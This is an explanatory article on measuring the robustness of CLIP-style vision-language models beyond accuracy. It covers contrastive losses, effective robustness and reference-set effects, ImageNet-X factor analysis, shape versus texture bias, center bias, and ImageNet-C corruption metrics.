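# Measuring the robustness of vision-language models beyond classification accuracy

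## How contrastive models work and what robustness means

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching images and texts close together in a shared space. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Google's SigLIP is another example. People use such models to sort pictures into categories, to search photo collections with a typed phrase, and as the visual part of systems like LLaVA, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. In all of these uses, the model will receive images unlike the ones in its test set, such as blurred images, objects seen from odd angles, and things that aren't on any list of categories. Research on robustness measures how well a model performs on such images, usually by classification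 accuracy, which misses a good deal.

### Two encoders, one space

The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same size. The model scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

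Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Training the model to predict only which caption belongs to which image was four times as efficient as the better of their two word-predicting baselines.

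Training runs in batches of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP). The two encoders produce an N × N table of cosines, in which the N true pairs lie on the diagonal. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine between image i and text j, and t for a positive multiplier. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which converts a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The loss is small when the true caption's number is close to one. A second term does the same down each column to match each text to its image, and the full loss averages the two terms over the batch. The procedure treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for the image, which is sometimes a mistake, since two photos of beagles may well have interchangeable captions.

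The multiplier t is the inverse of the temperature. Training adjusts t along with the network's weights. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which makes t about 14, and capped t at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

SigLIP drops the competition between captions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question: do this image and this text belong together? With z = 1 for a true pair and z = −1 for any other, the loss for a cell is

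−log σ( z·(t·sᵢⱼ + b) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The total loss is the sum of this over all cells, divided by N. The bias b, which is also learned, corrects for the imbalance between true and false pairs. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image has one true caption and 32,767 false ones. Zhai and colleagues start t at 10 and b at −10, so a pair with cosine zero starts with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, roughly in line with the share of true pairs in such a batch. (The sign of b follows their pseudocode. The formula printed in their paper subtracts b, which would start every pair with a match probability near 1.) Because no cell depends on the rest of its row, this loss needs less memory than the softmax loss. It also outperformed the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000, though the gap mostly closed at larger sizes.

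The two losses give the scores different meanings. With softmax, an image's probabilities sum to one across the candidate texts, so each probability depends on which other texts are included. With sigmoid, each probability is computed from one image-text pair alone, so an image can have a low probability for every text.

### Classifying one image

A trained model can classify images even though neither loss uses categories. Each category is written as a caption, and the model's prediction is the category whose caption best fits the image. Suppose the image is a photo of a dog and the list of categories has three entries.

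1. Put each class name into a prompt: "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a wolf", "a photo of a cat".
2. Run the three prompts through the text encoder and keep the three vectors. They serve for every later image too.
3. Run the photo through the image encoder.
4. Take the cosines. Say they come out at 0.27 for dog, 0.24 for wolf and 0.21 for cat (invented figures, for illustration).
5. Multiply by t. The example code of *open clip*, an open-source package for these models, uses 100, which gives 27, 24 and 21.
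6. Apply the softmax. Dog gets 95.0%, wolf 4.7% and cat 0.2%.

The answer is "dog", with a confidence of 95%. If only the multiplier changes, the same cosines give 48%, 31% and 20% at t = 14.3, CLIP's starting value, and 34%, 33% and 32% at t = 1. "Dog" ranks first each time because multiplying by a positive number cannot reorder the cosines. The temperature therefore strongly affects how confident the model appears, but not which label it picks.

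This is zero-shot classification: nobody trains the model on labelled examples of the task. The term can mislead because Radford and colleagues mean that the *dataset* is new to the model, though the kinds of objects in it may be familiar. For example, the 400 million web images used for training surely include many dogs.

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy, partly because bare class names are ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare names. Averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

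### Three properties under one name

Work on CLIP files at least three different properties under robustness.

One meaning of robustness is accuracy under distribution shift, where the test images change but the list of correct labels stays the same. For example, sketches of dogs and cats might replace photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a new source, from synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with noise, blur or a change of style. Across 204 ImageNet models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Some researchers also include robustness to deliberate attacks. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combines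 seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and eleven attacks in one benchmark.

Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two models each label 70 of 100 sketches correctly, one with 70% confidence on every image and the other with 99%. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first model's confidence lets a user estimate how many answers will be wrong.

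The remaining property is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the ability to flag an image that belongs to none of the listed classes. If the three-way classifier above receives an image of a teapot, the softmax still divides 100% of the probability among dog, wolf and cat. An accuracy test never exposes this problem because all of its images belong to the listed classes.

A single accuracy figure therefore cannot measure all three properties. Changing the temperature t alters calibration but not accuracy. Adding images of teapots does not change how the model labels dogs. Researchers have to measure whether the three properties correlate in real models.

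Many papers use "OOD" for shifted images of listed classes as well as for images of unlisted classes, and some use both senses within a few pages. A model that handles "OOD data" may therefore be one that correctly labels a sketch of a dog, a listed class, or one that declines to label a teapot, an unlisted class. These behaviours are nearly opposite, so it is clearer to reserve "OOD detection" for recognising images of unlisted classes.

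### Effective robustness

Even for accuracy under shift, the raw number is hard to interpret, because ranking models by it favors those that are more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five.

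Their remedy is effective robustness. For a model f,

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(reference accuracy of f)

Here β is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model with the same reference accuracy. To find β, they take many standard models, trained on ImageNet alone with no special measures for robustness, and fit a straight line to their shifted accuracy against their reference accuracy. They first transform both accuracies with the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This makes a rise from 90% to 95% count for more than a rise from 50% to 55%, which is appropriate because the first halves the errors. The line fits the transformed accuracies closely. Its r² rounds to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and is 0.83 for the worst fit among the four natural shifts that involve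 a new dataset.

Take the best CLIP model of 2021. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. Wang and colleagues list a standard ResNet-101, an older kind of image classifier, with the same 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.3% on ImageNetV2. Suppose the baseline line has slope 1 and passes through that ResNet. (The slope is an assumption to keep the arithmetic short.)

- The logit of 0.762 is 1.1637, and the logit of 0.643 is 0.5884. The line is therefore "reference logit minus 0.5753".
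- For CLIP the line predicts 1.1637 − 0.5753 = 0.5884, which converts back to 64.3%.
- CLIP's effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.3 = 5.8 percentage points.

The drop predicted by the line depends on a model's ImageNet accuracy. For a model at 90% on ImageNet, the line predicts 83.5%, a drop of 6.5 points, whereas the ResNet dropped 11.9. Using the ResNet's drop as the baseline would therefore make the stronger model look robust when it is only more accurate.

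One baseline model is too few, though. The ResNet-50 in the same table has almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.1%) but scores only 62.7% on ImageNetV2. CLIP would be more than seven points above a line through that model. Taori and colleagues fitted their ImageNetV2 line to 78 models for this reason.

They also define relative robustness as the change a technique makes to a model's accuracy on the shifted test set. This measure is needed because a technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets.

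CLIP looked like a breakthrough by this measure. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under seven natural shifts. They said the cause could be the large and varied training data, the language supervision, or the absence of any tuning to ImageNet.

### The choice of reference set

The calculation above has a hidden assumption, that ImageNet is a fair reference for both models. The ResNet trained on ImageNet. CLIP did not.

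Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the choice of reference test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photos, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models' line and so appeared more robust. When they used a second reference set built from YFCC's own images, the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

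A model tends to score lower on a reference set unlike its training data. The line then predicts a low shifted score, so an ordinary result looks like a surplus. As a result, whichever group of models was trained on data less like the reference set tends to appear more robust.

Shi and colleagues propose to control for both references at once. They replace the line with a plane,

β(x, y) = expit( w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + c )

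where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets and expit undoes the logit. CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, a public web collection, averaged 6.0 points of effective robustness over four shifts when ImageNet was the only reference. With two references the average was 0.0. For the YFCC models it went from 2.6 to 0.8. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the share of variance that the fit explains rose from 22% to 98% in the LAION comparison.

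Adding a second predictor cannot worsen the fit on the models used for fitting, so it is better to test on models left out. Shi and colleagues ran this test on CLIP models that others had already trained on LAION. The second predictor reduced the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6, although the plane still left a surplus of 7.5 points unexplained on ImageNet-R.

CLIP labels 88.9% of ImageNet-R correctly, and anyone who needs to recognise cartoons of dogs can expect roughly that accuracy. But CLIP's robustness advantage mostly reflects what its training data cover, so one can no longer attribute it to the contrastive method itself.

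The remedy requires knowing what each model trained on, a practical flaw that Shi and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, so nobody can hold out a proper reference sample from it. The method also makes the doubtful assumption that the shifted test sets still differ in distribution from the training data of models trained on much of the web. For most well-known models, only the single-reference figure is available, and it is safest for comparing models with the same training data.

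### A study of 255 models

Most comparisons of CLIP with other classifiers measure only accuracy. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, NeurIPS 2023) tests 83 CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers on all three properties: calibration, OOD detection and accuracy as visual conditions vary. The extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), adds new dimensions and covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet (trained further on its labelled images) and 127 ImageNet classifiers.

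| Dimension | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Visual factors | ImageNet-X: ImageNet validation images with labels for pose, size, background and seven other factors | Accuracy on each factor |
| Shape or texture | Images whose shape and texture point to different classes | Share of decisions that follow shape |
| OOD detection | ImageNet against six sets of images from other classes | How well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images |
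| Calibration | ImageNet and six shifted versions of it | Gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE); negative log-likelihood |
| Retrieval | Flickr30K and MSCOCO, two sets of captioned photos | Share of queries with a correct item in the top five |
| 3D awareness | Pairs of views of an object or scene; corruptions that respect depth, at five severities | Share of points matched correctly; accuracy |
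| Image and language parts together | ImageNet-D: synthetic images, four answer options each | Accuracy of CLIP-type models against LLaVA |

The zero-shot models use image encoders that include convolutional networks and vision transformers, and their training sets range from 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. The main sources are LAION and OpenAI's private collection, known as WIT. The ImageNet classifiers fall into three groups: models trained on ImageNet alone, models pre-trained on unlabelled images with a contrastive method, and models pre-trained on much larger image collections.

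In an analysis that borrows from Taori and colleagues, Tu and colleagues plot the measure for most dimensions against classification accuracy, with one dot per model, and look for groups of models that depart from the common trend. Their axes use the probit, a transformation much like the logit. If LAION-trained models form one line and WIT-trained models another, Tu and colleagues count the training source as an influence. They check architecture, the amount of data, the contrastive loss, fine-tuning and the wording of prompts the same way.

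This is mostly an observational design. Tu and colleagues compared existing public models, which usually differ in more than one respect. A gap between the LAION and WIT lines may come from the images, the captions, or some other difference between the training runs. The comparisons in which they fine-tuned the same starting model in several ways, or held the architecture fixed, are better evidence about causes. The reference-set problem also applies, since nearly all the classification tests derive from ImageNet, which the 127 classifiers and the fine-tuned CLIP models were trained on.

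Web-trained models may also have been trained on some of the test images. Tu and colleagues consider this a minor concern because earlier checks found only isolated effects, and because they care more about relative trends than absolute scores. Wang and colleagues, however, concluded from their own check that overlap could account for at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Focusing on relative trends addresses the problem well when both models were trained on the same web data, but much less well when CLIP is compared with a classifier that wasn't trained on web data.

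## Robustness to pose, size, background, shape and texture

A model can be less accurate on a new set of photographs than on ImageNet for several reasons, such as smaller objects, odder angles or busier backgrounds, and the two accuracy figures don't show which are responsible. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate these causes by adding labels to the original ImageNet images. Trained annotators recorded how each of the 50,000 validation images, plus 12,000 training images, differs from typical images of its class.

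### How ImageNet-X labels an image

One annotator compares each image with three prototypes, which are the images of that class that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly with the highest confidence. The annotator marks which of sixteen factors differ between the image and the prototypes, then describes the difference in a few words. "Pose" also covers differences in where the object sits in the frame. "Subcategory" means a distinct type within a class, such as a minivan among cars.

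Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 validation images and background for 35,467, because two photos rarely share a pose or a background. To find the main difference, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues keep one top factor per image, choosing the ticked factor whose text vector is closest to that of the annotator's description. Of the 48,868 images Tu and colleagues used, 16,080 have pose as their top factor and 15,441 have background, but only 286 have texture and 157 have "larger" (an object that dominates the image). Their main analysis covers the ten factors with more than 150 images.

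Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measure a model's weakness on a factor with an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the model errs equally often on those images and on others. For a vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy, the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.1 for texture, subcategory and occlusion. It therefore mislabelled about a third of the images in those groups.

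Tu and colleagues instead apply effective robustness, the surplus over expected accuracy, to one factor at a time. For a model f and a factor k,

ρₖ(f) = accuracy of f on images with factor k − βₖ(overall accuracy of f)

Here βₖ is the accuracy on factor k that the trend across models predicts from overall accuracy.

### CLIP models against ImageNet classifiers

Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models have higher factor-level robustness than ImageNet models on six of the ten factors: subcategory, smaller, color, shape, texture and larger. CLIP models do worse on pose and partial view (an object cut off by the edge of the photo), and follow the common trend on background. Tu and colleagues don't say where pattern, the tenth factor, falls. They read these results off scatter plots, so they report the direction of each difference but not its size.

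A model can handle a factor better than other models and still be less accurate when that factor is present. Every model in the study, including CLIP, is less accurate on images labelled "smaller", "shape" or "texture" than on ImageNet-X as a whole.

CLIP's lead on six of ten factors is also less of a general advantage than it sounds. Each image has one top factor, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the sixteen factors. If two models have the same overall accuracy, one can't be ahead on some factors without being behind on others. The six factors on which CLIP leads cover 20% of the images, while pose and partial view cover 34%. If the models tie on everything else, a one-point deficit on pose and partial view balances a 1.7-point lead on the other six. At equal overall accuracy, CLIP models therefore get more of the unusual cases right and fewer of the common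 ones.

Some groups are also small enough for chance to affect the results. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for pose but 3.2 for the "larger" group. In their supplement, Tu and colleagues report that CLIP models also tend to lead on the remaining six factors, but these have only 40 to 125 images each.

Robustness also depends on the source of the training data. CLIP models trained on LAION and those trained on OpenAI's WIT data form separate trend lines on every factor. LAION models are more robust to changes in shape, while WIT models are more robust to changes in background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs all lie on the same line, which suggests that the kind of data matters more here than the amount.

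Tu and colleagues suspect that CLIP trails on pose because of data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 many times while varying one augmentation. Stronger random cropping made the model more robust to pose and partial view, but less robust to subcategory and small objects. CLIP shows the opposite pattern on all four factors, which fits the suspicion, but Tu and colleagues didn't test it by retraining CLIP models with different cropping.

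### What the annotated subsets cannot separate

Natural images rarely differ from the prototypes in only one way. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that "larger" tends to occur with "partial view", "color" with "pattern", and "subcategory" with "shape". Keeping only the top factor for each image leaves out other factors that still affect the model's prediction. For example, if a model fails on a close-up of a teapot with its spout outside the frame, the error may be attributed to "larger" even though the crop caused it.

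The subsets also contain different classes. Dog images vary more than average in pose and background, and less in color, pattern and size. Clothing and household goods vary more in color and pattern, and less in pose. If a CLIP model confused dog breeds more often than an ImageNet classifier with the same overall accuracy, it would score lower on pose even if a dog's pose never affected its predictions. Factor-level effective robustness doesn't correct for this, because it controls only for overall accuracy.

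Comparing models within a group of classes would help, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues sort ImageNet into 17 such groups. But the 157 images under "larger" would then average about nine per group. Errors in ImageNet's labels also complicate the results, since they are most common on the factors where models do worst.

Reading these results causally is therefore risky. They show which kinds of photographs CLIP models do relatively badly on, but finding out whether a particular factor is responsible requires changing only that factor in the image.

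### Shape against texture

Robert Geirhos and colleagues designed cue-conflict images to do something like this for shape and texture. A style-transfer program combines the shape of one object with the surface of another, giving, for example, an elephant with the fur of a dog. If a model answers "elephant", the decision follows shape. If it answers "dog", the decision follows texture. The set has 1,280 images from 16 broad classes, of which 80 have the same class for both cues and drop out. Shape bias is then

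shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N counts the decisions of each kind. If a model picks the shape class on 480 images, the texture class on 320 and something else on 400, its shape bias is 480/800, or 0.60.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for humans and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, reaches about 60%. Tu and colleagues likewise found that zero-shot CLIP models have more shape bias than the other groups of models they tested. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since of two models trained on LAION-80M, the larger ViT-L/14 has a shape bias of 54% and the smaller ViT-B/32 has 63%.

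Fine-tuning on ImageNet can remove much of this bias, depending on the method. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP models in four ways:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on class labels | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the image encoder to predict class labels. Contrastive fine-tuning keeps CLIP's original kind of loss, matching images to captions made from the class names. Both use the same ImageNet photographs, so the fall from 0.575 to 0.401 can't be due to the photographs alone.

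Models fine-tuned at higher input resolution also had less shape bias, by 6 to 12 points in all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues compared. For a ViT-B/32, going from 224 to 384 pixels lowered shape bias from 0.45 to 0.33. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to two points, while accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have had their natural textures replaced, fell by one to six.

### Does image-text alignment sustain the shape bias?

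Tu and colleagues think that the alignment between images and text may be fundamental to shape bias, because the fine-tuning methods that preserve this alignment also preserve the bias. Two of those methods, CoOp and Tip-Adapter, are weak evidence. CoOp learns the prompt and Tip-Adapter adds a small store of labelled examples, but both leave the image encoder frozen, so a large change in the bias would be surprising. The remaining evidence is a comparison between ordinary and contrastive fine-tuning on two models. Contrastive fine-tuning may preserve the bias because it keeps images aligned with text, or because it changes the encoder less.

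Results from ResNets and vision transformers don't clearly support the idea that training on text produces shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues found a shape bias of 20.8% in CLIP's ResNet-50, slightly below the 22.2% of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Tu and colleagues did report strong shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders, but their collection also includes the newer ConvNeXt design. Among vision transformers, Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 45.4% in a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on a larger set of ImageNet labels, close to the 47.3% that Tu and colleagues report for a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. Both figures are below 50%, so this CLIP model is "shape-biased" only in comparison with most ImageNet classifiers.

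The amount of training affects texture bias even when the objective stays fixed. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one CLIP-type ViT-B/16 through 65 passes over its training data. The model started with a strong texture bias, which then declined steadily.

Text is also not necessary for a model to rely on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based models trained on images alone. Language can apparently help, though. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that adding guidance from a language model moved small image classifiers from texture toward shape. But the explanation that Tu and colleagues offer is too strong. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that contrastive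 fine-tuning preserves a bias that ordinary fine-tuning reduces.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict test measures shape bias as a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the test's images are also hard to recognise. People agreed well about the shapes (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29). *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows that masking the texture in the background raises shape-bias scores, even though the object's shape is unchanged.

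Better tests have changed conclusions about ImageNet classifiers more than conclusions about CLIP. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and color one at a time, and concluded that convolutional networks mainly use local shape. Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images that show a shape or a texture separately, and scored models by how high they rank the correct class among all classes. Three CLIP models trained on LAION, each with a linear classifier on top, showed a significant shape preference on these images, though only one of the three had differed significantly from no preference on the earlier test images. The shape preference of CLIP's vision transformers therefore seems real, but it isn't unique to CLIP, since DINOv2, which trains on images without captions, also showed a significant shape preference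 on the new images.

### Objects away from the center

ImageNet-X counts an object's position as part of its pose, so it can't show whether position matters by itself. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of position on 17 CLIP-family models. It uses 418 photos from the What'sUp dataset, each showing an object on, under or beside a table or chair. The model has to choose between four captions: the object, the furniture, both (the right answer), and a distractor. An object on the furniture is usually near the center of the photo.

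All 17 models did worse when the object was off-center. The drop ranged from 17.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (from 94.2% to 76.7%) to 56 points for a version of EVA02, another CLIP-type model (from 89.5% to 33.5%). Several models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must be systematically choosing a wrong caption. In Chew and colleagues' example, that caption names only the chair.

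These gaps are larger than position alone would produce, since the photos also vary in object size and context. To isolate position, Chew and colleagues made a second set, GRID, by pasting one small object of fixed size onto a textured background, either in the middle or near the edge. Across the four models with exact reported figures, accuracy averaged 25.5% in the middle and 22.1% near the edge. This gap of 3.4 points is a relative loss of about an eighth, but it is far smaller than the gaps on What'sUp. Competition from a second, larger object in the What'sUp photos probably accounts for much of the difference.

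Chew and colleagues trace center bias to pooling, the step that condenses the whole image into one vector. In many CLIP models, a special class token collects information from all patches of the image. In their examples, this token attends mostly to the center, although the vectors of individual patches still carry information about objects near the edge. They therefore stop the token from attending to itself in the last layer and share the freed attention among the patches. Off-center accuracy on What'sUp rose by 8.9 points on average, but the gap on GRID barely changed (3.45 points before, 3.43 after). This makes sense because the remedy raises the weight of every patch by the same proportion and so doesn't favor the edges.

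Center bias could contribute to CLIP's weak results on pose. But Chew and colleagues did not test ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so it is unclear whether CLIP models have more center bias than those classifiers.

### Fruit in unusual colors

In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested robustness to color with pictures of fruit and vegetables. They combined 37 class names with nine colors to get 333 phrases such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images for each, and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 6,050 images. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 81.02% on the standard test images to 51.25% on the color variants. In one example, the model's prediction for a yellow eggplant shifts toward lemon.

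This seems to conflict with ImageNet-X, where color is one of the factors on which CLIP models lead other models. But Gare and colleagues tested only CLIP with a ResNet-50, so their result doesn't show how CLIP compares with other models. Gavrikov and colleagues found almost no sign of CLIP's shape preference in that architecture, so a CLIP vision transformer might do better. Color is also more useful for telling a lemon from a lime than for recognising most ImageNet classes.

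Gare and colleagues attribute the 30-point fall to color alone, but their test doesn't isolate color. The new set includes sketches, drawings and artificially colored fruit, and it comes from a different source than the standard test images. It also contains ordinary combinations, such as green apples, which would make the fall smaller. Recoloring the standard test photos and changing nothing else would give a cleaner estimate of color's effect.

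## Robustness to image corruptions and changes of viewpoint

Corruption benchmarks use a program to degrade the standard test photos. The object, its pose and its label stay the same.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The best-known benchmark of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 corruptions in four families:

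- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption is applied at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs on degradations it was not trained on.

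Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E(f, s, c) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

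Suppose a model mislabels 30%, 36%, 44%, 56% and 70% of foggy images as severity rises from 1 to 5, and AlexNet mislabels 55%, 62%, 70%, 78% and 85% (invented figures). The error rates sum to 236 for the model and 350 for AlexNet, so the model's corruption error on fog is 236/350, or 67%.

Models that are more accurate in general score better on mCE, as they do on raw accuracy under shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts the clean error at each severity before dividing. If the clean errors are 24% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet, the sums become 236 − 120 = 116 and 350 − 217.5 = 132.5, and the relative corruption error is 88%. Most of the model's lead over AlexNet came from its clean accuracy. Real models show a similar pattern. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's, but its clean error is only 55% of AlexNet's, and by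 the relative measure it is less robust than AlexNet.

### Results for contrastive models

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image-only encoder of the same name and compares it with recent contrastive encoders. Each encoder stayed frozen while a linear classifier on top of it was trained on ImageNet's labelled photos.

| Encoder | Training material | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) |
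|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (PE Core) | Images with text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images with text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4 | 19.6 |

PE Core and SigLIP 2 are almost tied on clean images but more than seven points apart on corrupted ones. The model with the best score was never trained on captions, so this kind of robustness doesn't require training on text. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the table which kind of training is better.

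Some of the apparent progress since older results may come from higher image resolution. *DINOv2* (2023) reported an error of 45.3 for a large CLIP model trained on LAION at a resolution of 224 pixels, whereas the 2025 tests used 448 or 512.

These tests used trained classifiers, so they also provide little evidence about zero-shot use. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) found that the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 at the highest severity averaged 39.6% over the 15 corruptions, with 25.3% on frosted glass blur and 53.5% on pixelation. *BATCLIP* (2024) found that most corruptions caused a noticeable drop even at severity 1, the mildest level. At severity 5, Gaussian noise cut the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 90.1% to 37.9%.

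Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models averaged 11.8% below matching ImageNet classifiers on synthetic shifts and deliberate attacks combined. But the CLIP models were already 14 to 17 points behind on clean ImageNet, so the average doesn't show that corruption harms them more.

ImageNet-C may also be a weaker test for web-trained models than it was for ImageNet classifiers. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Training on LAION therefore exposes a model to much of what the benchmark tests. Their alternative applies six artificial distortions to photos from 16 broad classes. One distortion rebuilds the photo from small tiles of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

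The scores of nine models pre-trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs vary much more on LAION-C than on other common benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27 points against an average of about 10. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the distortions are new to the models. But they had tuned the distortions so that either people or a ViT-B would fall to chance at the highest intensity, and a hard test can separate models even when its distortions are familiar. Their measurement of image features is better evidence that the distortions are new, since LAION is about 70 from LAION-C and only about 40 from ImageNet-C on a standard measure of distance between image collections. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

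### Embedding variance collapse

Accuracy shows that corruption hurts, but not what happens to the image vectors. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the vectors lie. Let zᵢ be the vector of image i, z̄ the mean over all images, z̄_c the mean over class c, and C the number of classes. Then

between-class variance = (1/C) Σ_c ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²

within-class variance = (1/C) Σ_c (mean of ‖zᵢ − z̄_c‖² over the images of class c)

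On CIFAR-100-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to small images from 100 classes, both within-class and between-class variance fall as severity rises. A blurred wolf's vector moves closer to those of other blurred wolves, but also to those of blurred lamps. Bao and colleagues call this embedding variance collapse. Across 76 test conditions (15 corruptions at five severities, plus clean images), accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with between-class variance and 0.86 with within-class variance.

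They explain the collapse with a simplified model of two classes. Each image vector combines class features of squared strength m, irrelevant features such as background (r), a pattern that the corruption adds to every image alike (d), and random noise (n). Severity s scales the last two. Because the encoder then shrinks every vector to length one, the variances approach

between-class: m / (m + r + s²(d + n))

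within-class: (r + s²n) / (m + r + s²(d + n))

With m = 2, r = 6, d = 6 and n = 2, as s goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the between-class variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.05, and the within-class variance falls from 0.75 to 0.50 to 0.35. Both fall because the corruption takes up part of a fixed length, which leaves less for everything else.

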